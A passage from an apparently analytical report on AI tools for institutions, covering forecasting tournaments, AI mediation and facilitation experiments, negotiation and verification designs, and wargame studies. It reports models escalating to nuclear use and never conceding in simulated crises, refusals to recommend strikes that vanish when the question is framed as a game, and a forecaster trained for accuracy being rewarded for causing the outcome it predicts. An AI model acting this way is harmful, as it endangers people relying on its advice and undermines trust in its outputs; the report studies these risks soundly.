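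Metaculus avoids some of these problems. It compares ten professional forecasters, called Pros, with the ten bots that did best on other questions. The Pros have three days per question and can discuss it, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. The table gives the bot team's score in each contest, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome the Pros put at 70%.

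| Contest | Bot team's score | Bots' probability where Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four contests. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score between −4.87 and 2.37, so either team could be the better one. The summer result, published in December, was even closer, although people still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, because weaker bots lowered its score.

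On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won one of Metaculus's seasonal Cups, which are open to both people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a field of hundreds, in which AI systems came first, second and fifth. A man in Texas had built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. This is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros, because the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and luck helps decide who wins in a field that large.

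The price may matter more to an institution than the ranking. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Rare, distant and unprecedented events

Tournament questions have to be resolved soon, and most concern fairly ordinary events. Typical questions in the spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Two thirds of the yes/no questions resolved as no, so expecting little change worked well.

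A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 3% and a system's forecast is 1%. On average, this error adds only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 to its Brier score, too little to notice among a few hundred questions. But a regulator who relied on the forecast would underestimate the danger by two thirds.

Even the best forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Superforecasters' advantage may also shrink over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions that they answered in 2022 and that were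 resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate. No one has been able to run the same test on AI forecasters, because they have not been good for long enough.

Researchers can't easily test a model's forecasting by asking about past events, because the model may have read what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that told models to pretend they did not know the outcomes and found a 52% gap in Brier scores. The synthesis casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because they relied on questions that had already been resolved.

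Institutions have least reason to trust forecasting tools on how capable AI will be next year, which is one of the things they most need to know. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. That summer, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems during 2026. Starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly may be a bad method when a technology keeps doing things for the first time. Alternatively, forecasters may have made one large mistake about the speed of progress that affected their answers to every question.

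### What happens if we do X?

Policymakers usually want to know what would happen if they chose one option instead of another. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because a forecast about an option that nobody chooses can't be checked against an outcome.

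Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that 20% of new AI models are dangerous, and that a regulator restricts 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Restriction halves the risk of a serious incident, from 40% to 20% for a dangerous model and from 2% to 1% for a safe one. The conditional probabilities are then:

- among restricted models, (0.18 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.01) / 0.26 ≈ 14%
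- among unrestricted models, (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.02) / 0.74 ≈ 3%

The regulator mostly restricts models that were already dangerous, so correct forecasts give a higher chance of an incident if it restricts a model (14%) than if it does not (3%). An official who asked for both forecasts might mistakenly conclude that restrictions cause incidents.

The official needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices for the same model. One approach is to ask for separate forecasts for dangerous and safe models, and to split the cases further by anything else that affects both the decision and the outcome. AI could do this for far more combinations than people could, but the approach fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor. At least one company tries something similar, and Astral Codex Ten reports no known studies of how well it works. The institute plans to test causal forecasts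 in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with a single change. The replays would provide correct answers for scoring the forecasts, though only about the game.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

People act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a medicine shortage is 60% likely if nobody acts, but the government works harder to prevent it the more likely it seems. Suppose also that publishing a forecast of *p* reduces the risk to 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the risk falls to 30% and the forecast looks too pessimistic, even though it was useful. Only a forecast of 40% would match the resulting risk, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

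A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. Depositors might, for example, run on a bank whenever a trusted system puts the bank's chance of failure above 20%. If the bank fails 99% of the time with a run and 5% of the time without one, forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Training the system only for accuracy would therefore reward it for causing the run.

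These numbers are invented. Most tournament forecasts have no effect on events, so we can learn little from tournaments about how large the problem is. The problem should grow if many institutions consult the same few systems. A central bank could keep such forecasts confidential, or it could ask for both the risk if nobody responds and the risk given the likely response. But the last two are conditional forecasts, which have the weaknesses described above.

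### Scenarios, track records and sources

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a system that would make forecasts as easy to get as search results. A user would ask a vague question, and the system would work out precise versions, forecast each one, explain the answers and warn where its track record is weak. Commercial services such as FutureSearch's already do much of this, but they still need better calibration on unfamiliar questions, where base rates help least.

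Scenario-planning tools are less developed. In Forethought's design, a user describes a situation and a possible action. The system identifies the main actors and simulates their decisions in ordinary language, while a "game master" model determines what happens next. After hundreds of runs, it reports the common outcomes and the moments where a small change made a large difference. Forethought thinks existing models could support a basic version. Some commercial work comes close to this design. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the startup Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector.

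Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and repeating the simulation doesn't solve this. If 300 of 500 runs end in a trade war, the chance of a trade war isn't necessarily 60%, because the same game master made the same assumptions in every run. Forethought suggests testing the method on historical situations and on the parts of a scenario that resolve early. Until the method has been tested, such tools are safer for finding possibilities a team has overlooked than for estimating probabilities.

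Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) also proposes two tools for judging claims. Reliability tracking would let people look up how accurate someone's past statements on a topic have been, and would flag people with bad records. Provenance tracing would show where a claim or figure came from and how robust it is. Both are essentially still designs, although parts exist. For example, the forecasting startup Preseen is trying to score news pundits' records so that its system can rely on the more accurate ones. Many chatbots link to sources but don't assess them.

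Tracing claims to their sources seems more useful to a ministry than tracking reliability, because it could reveal that five briefings all took an estimate from one consultant's report. But it would work only for published or shared sources, and much of government relies on conversations and classified material. Reliability tracking requires statements definite enough to be wrong. An adviser who says an attack "may well" happen can't get a bad record, so scoring could encourage vagueness unless the institution also required advisers to give probabilities.

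### Do decision-makers use forecasts?

US intelligence agencies funded the forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won and ran an internal prediction market for about a decade from 2010. The British government launched an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. These programmes show that officials will make forecasts, but not that ministers will act on them.

There is less evidence about AI forecasts, and most of it comes from people who sell them. Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), an investor on Mantic's board says that some companies and government agencies have already integrated its system. Mantic declined to name its customers, and neither account identifies a decision that a forecast changed. The most eager buyers are hedge funds, which can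 profit immediately from a better forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a clearer public example. It presents forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and publishes the systems' reasoning. It informs readers but is not part of any institution's procedure.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers often don't know what to do with a single probability. This may be a bigger obstacle to using forecasts than inaccuracy. Decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. AI systems can answer these questions at once, whereas reconvening a panel of experts is slow and expensive.

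Ignoring a forecast is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million. It is worth taking if the loss is more than 20% likely, so a change in the forecast from 60% to 70% doesn't affect the decision, however accurate the forecast is, while a change from 25% to 15% reverses it. Departments would get more use from forecasts if they worked out the threshold first and asked only about events whose probability might be near it. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers for a similar reason, and complains that decision-makers would not ask many of ForecastBench's questions.

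Other obstacles are political. Forethought points out that a tool can be good for an organisation and still go unused, because a person or group inside the organisation has to risk their own reputation and resources to introduce it. A minister may also prefer not to ask for a forecast of a project, because if the project failed, an inquiry would quote any warning the forecast contained.

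## Tests of deliberation, negotiation and verification tools

People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what to do. A finance ministry and a security agency may both put the chance that a new AI model causes serious harm at 10%, yet one may want to approve the model and the other to block it. Thousands of people have taken part in tests of AI tools that help groups discuss their disagreements. More ambitious tools, which would negotiate deals between rivals or check that the rivals keep them, are mostly still designs.

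### How the Habermas Machine works

Much of the recent work on AI mediation starts from a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works in five steps:

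1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in an election, and shows the participants the leading drafts.
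5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner. The system then writes revised drafts, and they vote again.

The counting rule matters because a language model tends to produce several versions of the same idea. Suppose three drafts are near-copies of one compromise and a fourth is different. In a simple vote, three of five participants each pick a different version of the compromise, and the other two pick the fourth draft. The fourth draft wins, although a majority would have preferred any version of the compromise. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that stops near-copies from splitting the vote.

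A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, credits the simulated election with most of the system's success in winning endorsement. It also warns that the second model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, and so cast the wrong simulated votes for them. They can still vote against the drafts they see, but they never see those the simulated election eliminated.

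### What the experiments found

Over 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The researchers chose the mediators at random from the participants, trained them briefly and offered them a bonus for winning, so the result does not show that the machine beats professionals. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

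Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

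Participants who read one another's opinions without a mediator did not converge, so exposure to other views does not explain the effect. The AI may not explain it either, because groups converged to a similar extent when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. This suggests that most of the effect may come from the procedure of writing privately and then judging a joint statement. If so, the AI's main advantage is that it takes seconds rather than the minutes a human mediator takes.

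The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include, so participants changed their minds using only what the group already knew.

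Later experiments have tested other kinds of AI mediation, but no independent team appears to have repeated this one with the Habermas Machine.

### What agreement can hide

A group can agree on a statement because it is vague. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus. Its scoring guide gives the example "the wage should be fair", which may win wide support without settling what the wage should be. An institution could check for this by asking two officials to separately apply the statement to the same ten cases. If they disagree on half the cases, the group has agreed on little more than wording.

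The statement may also leave out what a minority cared about. Tessler and colleagues tested for this by using a language model to place each text on a scale from one side of the question to the other. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their criticism had an effect. But the scale measures a statement's overall position, so a statement on immigration could be at a fair midpoint and still omit the concern that a minority considered decisive.

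Even a precise statement that includes everyone's concerns can be wrong. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. If five officials all wrongly believe that a model passed a safety test, the machine will probably help them agree to release the model.

Critics have also questioned what the endorsements mean. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it was objective. Participants in the main procedure knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Researchers could test this objection by randomly telling people that either a human or an AI wrote the same statement, then comparing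 how many in each group endorse it.

Others object to aiming for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion engineered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* on how the choice of training data, target and counting rule builds in one idea of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. A minister could use such a statement to see which points remain in dispute, but the system should then be scored on how accurately the statement describes the dispute as well as on how many people approve of it.

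Participants in these experiments wrote to a machine and never spoke to one another. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI that strengthens the human and relational side of democratic participation. Such relationships matter more in a cabinet or a treaty body, whose members have to work together after the vote, than in a single consultation.

### AI facilitators in live discussions

An AI system can also join a conversation as a facilitator, summarising the discussion and inviting quiet members to speak. To test whether this improves decisions, researchers can give groups a "hidden profile" task, in which each member knows some facts the others don't and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Groups often fail because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

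The two largest of these tests had different results on whether an AI facilitator improves a group's decision. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*) had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sporting event with an AI facilitator, a human facilitator, a written reminder to share information, or no help. Members shared more information with the AI's help, but neither the AI nor the human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task and found that 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one.

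In the city task, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city, so groups began with a shared mistake. In the hiring task, each member's information favoured a different one of the three candidates, so one member initially leaned towards the right candidate. A ministry whose staff have all read the same misleading briefing is closer to the city task, where facilitation did not help. The results could also differ because the facilitator in the hiring task used a newer model, stepped in only when it judged that it could help, and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

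Part of the improvement in the hiring task may also reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with an AI facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Members held six private facts about the best candidate between them, but mentioned an average of only 1.7 without AI, 1.9 when the AI messaged each member privately and 2.3 when it addressed the whole group. Private messages raised accuracy as much as group messages did, although they did not significantly increase the number of facts shared.

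The facilitator in this experiment never saw the candidates' ratings, so an institution could use such a facilitator without giving it the underlying files. The facilitator would still read whatever people typed into the discussion.

### Summaries of public consultations

Governments already use AI for the simpler task of making sense of thousands of public comments. Weinberg (2026) describes several cases in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*. Taiwan's vTaiwan project uses Polis, an open-source tool that finds clusters of agreement. Engaged California began with the question of how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use issue. None of these projects is known to have used the Habermas Machine, and Weinberg presents them as evidence of scale rather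 than of better decisions.

Weinberg warns that AI summaries often make people sound more united than they are. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A five-page summary that gave each concern space in proportion to its number of comments would spend a tenth of a page on them, and might fold them into a general point about "community impact". Organisers reading only the summary would not know anything was missing.

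One remedy is to show people how the system classified their comments and let them correct it. Organisers can also test how well the summary represents people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans', and compared how well AI summaries represented those who said yes and those who said no. A government could run the same check before it acts on a summary, and have staff read a random sample of the original comments.

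Participants also need time to read and write, however fast the AI works. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would make taking part easier, but a representative that misunderstood its client could agree to something the client would have rejected, and the client might never read the discussion.

### Dividing a budget

In a negotiation, people usually want different outcomes even when they have the same information. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a mild version of this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In two experiments with 879 people, groups of three discussed how to divide donations among charities, and their choices determined how the researchers spent $7,200. The second experiment compared two styles of AI facilitator with no facilitator.

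Neither style significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely after five minutes of discussion. Participants still preferred having the AI. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it did not make members' contributions more equal, and people wrote slightly fewer messages with the AI present. An institution that judged such a tool by a satisfaction survey would wrongly conclude that the tool had made participation more equal.

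The AI facilitator also affected how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one style of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the other. The transcripts suggest that the AI repeated participants' proposals in its summaries, which made unusual proposals more prominent. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it should be repeated, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect this large. Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that slanted statements from the Habermas Machine had changed opinions.

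The charity task was easier than most negotiations. Participants were not giving up their own money, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations. Two governments negotiating over AI can walk away, and each may gain by misleading the other. Participants also bargained for themselves, so the experiment cannot show how well an AI system would bargain for them.

### A deal that an equal split misses

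Forethought proposes automated negotiation in which AI systems would bargain for each party and a neutral system would find complicated deals in minutes. The gain would come mainly from trading concessions on issues that the parties value differently.

Suppose two countries are negotiating over data centre inspections and AI chip exports. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about getting its way on each. Country A gives 70 points to inspections and 30 to chips, while Country B gives 20 to inspections and 80 to chips.

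| Deal | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 35 + 15 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| A gets its way on inspections, B on chips | 70 | 80 |

Both countries do much better by trading than by meeting halfway. Skilled diplomats find such trades without AI when there are two issues. With 30 issues that have two possible outcomes each, there are over a billion possible packages, and software could search far more of them than people could.

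To find the trade, the mediator has to learn each side's priorities, and each side has a reason to lie about them. Suppose the mediator adjusts the deal until both countries have the same number of points. If both are honest, A gets its way on inspections and about 9% of what it wants on chips, and each country gets about 73 points. If A falsely claims to value inspections at 55 and chips at 45, the mediator gives it 20% of what it wants on chips instead of 9%. A's true score rises to 76, and B's falls to 64. If both countries claim to care equally about the two issues, the mediator finds no trade and may go back to meeting halfway, which leaves both worse off.

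Faster software does not remove negotiators' incentive to lie about how much they value a deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Their theorem assumes that both sides pursue their interests perfectly, whereas real negotiators make mistakes and may also care about their reputation in later talks. But AI advisers could make them better at finding profitable lies.

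Asking the countries to rank whole packages, as participants rank statements in the Habermas Machine, would avoid some of this. Both countries rank the trade above meeting halfway, so the mediator can find the trade without knowing any points. The countries also gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel. They could still lie about the order, and someone has to include the right package among the options.

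### Checking a rival without seeing its secrets

Rivals may reject a deal that would benefit both because neither could tell whether the other was keeping it. Inspections could solve this, but they could also reveal military or commercial secrets. Forethought proposes a trusted AI intermediary that examines the sensitive information and reports only whether each party is complying, and has discussed using the idea for arms inspections.

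Suppose two governments agree to limit the computing power that any company uses to train a model. A check might work like this:

1. The governments agree on the exact question and on the code of the program that will answer it.
2. Each company publishes a cryptographic hash of its training records. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone later alters the records, but does not reveal what they contain.
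3. The company loads the records into a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the computer's owner. The chip also signs a message identifying the program it is running, so the other government can confirm that it is the agreed one.
4. The program reads the records, reports whether the company exceeded the limit, and erases its copy.

Many of the parts needed for verification tools already exist. Hashes are in everyday use, and companies sell AI chips with secure enclaves. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim about hidden data without revealing the data, but applying them to an entire large training run would probably still take far too much computation. AI would contribute by reading messy records, such as emails and engineering notes, that a conventional program could not interpret.

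The hardest part is probably ensuring that the records are complete. A hash shows that a company has not changed its records since publishing the hash, but it cannot reveal a second data centre that the company never mentioned. Inspectors would still need outside evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. The hardware is another weak point, because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves with physical access to the machine. A government that wanted to cheat would have such access to any machine on its territory.

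Short answers can also leak secrets if there are enough of them. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities, so the agreement would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose that one training run in 1,000 breaks the limit, and that the program catches 95% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of legal runs. Among 1,000 runs, it would raise about 11 alarms, and probably only one of them would be real. Each alarm might force a company to reveal its secrets to clear its name, or start a diplomatic crisis if the company refused. A cheating company could also test records against the published code until it found some that the program would accept. Keeping the code secret would prevent this, but then the company could not check that the program wasn't spying on it.

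Similar tools might work better within one country, where a court or parliament can demand missing records. Forethought suggests using them to let the public hold institutions to account without exposing sensitive information. In Britain, for example, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people using faulty data from its Horizon computer system. Software with access to the Post Office's internal fault reports might have flagged that they contradicted its public assurances, but this would have helped only if someone outside the Post Office received the warning.

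### When better coordination means collusion

Forethought's sketches also include software that quickly identifies where a group agrees and disagrees, cheap AI arbitration of disputes, and a "magic network" that introduces people who would benefit from working together. Forethought researchers have debated whether such tools are more likely to enable healthy cooperation or collusion, and *AI Tools for Existential Security* warned that they could help cliques gain power.

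The objection that bad people can use good tools is especially strong here, because some conspiracies fail for the same reasons as worthwhile deals. Companies that agree to fix prices, for example, are often tempted to secretly undercut one another. Confidential monitoring would let each company confirm that the others were keeping to the agreement, without creating the shared records that investigators look for.

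A different obstacle for coup plotters is that they have to reveal themselves to find allies. If each officer they approach has a 10% chance of reporting them, they have only a 12% chance of approaching 20 without being reported. A matching service that revealed two people's interest only when both had expressed it would remove much of that danger. It would do the same for employees who want to report wrongdoing but are afraid to be the first.

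Tools that work in the open carry less of this risk because outsiders have a chance to object, as they do with a public consultation or a published treaty. They have no such chance with a confidential deal between a government and its main supplier. Some negotiations need secrecy to succeed, but the parties can usually disclose that they have made a deal, who is part of it and what it commits them to without revealing their private information. Two governments that limit dangerous training runs could usually accept that much disclosure, but a price-fixing cartel could not.

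## Simulated crises with human and AI players

When two governments cannot reach a deal, their dispute may become a crisis in which leaders have days or hours to decide whether to use force. Such crises are too rare for anyone to learn from experience whether AI improves these decisions. States have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years without using them in a crisis between great powers. Researchers can instead run a simulated crisis as often as they like, changing one thing each time, such as the adviser.

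In many recent simulations, an AI system plays the leader. These studies are relevant if governments let AI make decisions, and they give some idea of the advice a leader might receive. But no officials make decisions in them, so they can't show whether AI makes an institution's decisions better or worse. Testing that requires experiments in which people make the decisions and an AI advises them.

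### How a crisis simulation works

Militaries have long trained and planned with wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, originally with maps, counters and rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of language models on military decisions, takes from this tradition the lesson that a scenario needs plausible limits and meaningful choices. Simulations with AI players usually work like this:

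1. A scenario describes the dispute, such as a contested border, and what each side could lose.
2. Each player gets a role, with details of the state's forces and often of its leader's character.
3. The players choose from a menu of actions, which may run from concessions through sanctions to nuclear war.
4. The researchers score each action on an escalation scale, which they may hide from the players.
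5. They repeat the game, because a language model can choose differently each time, and compare runs that differ in one respect.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises early studies in which language models tended to escalate. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found this tendency in several models in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. The comparison with experts is valuable because a model's aggression is worrying mainly if it exceeds that of the officials it would advise or replace.

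### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the US and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and neither model saw the other's action until both had chosen. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

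At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In the table, the percentages include games that a model played against itself, but the wins do not.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
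| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It also won 0 of 4 open-ended games and 6 of 8 games with deadlines, but this is weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. Deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the change. Still, a ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have concluded that it was cautious.

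A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to the main text, accidents made GPT-5.2's already extreme choices worse, although some of the paper's footnotes describe both outcomes as deliberate.

Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

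The rules of the game may also help explain why the models refused to concede. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would usually lose ground, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede. In real crises, concessions can lead to a settlement, as when Kennedy privately agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These rules would probably have counted that as a loss. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the rules so that both sides gain from a settlement, then checking whether the models still refuse to concede.

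The models' forecasts matter more for their use as advisers. These forecasts were often accurate in open-ended games but sometimes badly wrong near a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. A minister who read Gemini's forecast without its reasoning would have missed the warning.

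### How much depends on the prompt

Newer models are still sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. It measured how often they chose military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. Chinese models behaved differently from American and European ones.

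Other differences are harder for an official to notice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites an evaluation based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. It also cites research in which models made different decisions when someone reworded the prompt or ran the same one again. The benchmark therefore repeats its questions, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios.

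An office that consults AI in a crisis could borrow this method. Suppose a model recommends a blockade in nine of ten runs when the prompt calls the other side's move "aggression", but in only two of ten when the prompt calls it "an exercise". The recommendation depends mostly on a judgement the office made before it asked, and a single run would not reveal this. Staff should settle what the other side is doing, or admit that they don't know, before they treat the blockade as the AI's advice.

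### Games, stakes and training texts

One common objection to these simulations is that nothing is at stake, so a model's choice to start a nuclear war in a game may not be a good guide to what it would recommend in a real crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides some support for this. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a real strike.

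The refusals are only somewhat reassuring, however, because military planners often work with hypothetical scenarios and exercises. A planner could unintentionally avoid a refusal by describing a real crisis in the usual format of an exercise. Human players in a wargame don't face real consequences either, so that alone doesn't explain why models were more aggressive than experts in the 2024 comparison. Fear may still explain part of the difference between games and real crises. Payne thinks it restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and models may have no equivalent.

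Another objection is that the models may be imitating what they have read, which includes thrillers, wargame reports and Cold War strategy. Payne's two countries resemble the Cold War superpowers, so the models could have been following a familiar script. He replies that the script didn't determine their choices, because each model played both sides and the three behaved very differently with the same background. The shared background can't explain the differences between the models, but it could still explain what they had in common. All three readily used tactical nuclear weapons, and Payne says one possible reason is Cold War writing that treats such weapons as usable. The origin of this habit may not matter much to an institution, since an adviser that learned it from old strategy books would still give bad advice. The origin does affect the remedy, because if the Cold War details trigger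 the habit, it should weaken in a scenario without them.

Developers also replace models faster than researchers can study them. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and the three models' win rates are almost no help in predicting how their successors would play. The sensitivity to framing has lasted longer. Lamparth and colleagues found it in 2024, and it appeared again in much newer models in the Greenland game. A government would have to repeat such tests on each model it planned to use, with its own prompts and deadlines.

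### Soldiers and officers advised by AI

Most experiments on people who receive AI advice have tested narrower decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied automation bias among 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually saw a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

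When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and members of the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing, but the description made little difference to the public.

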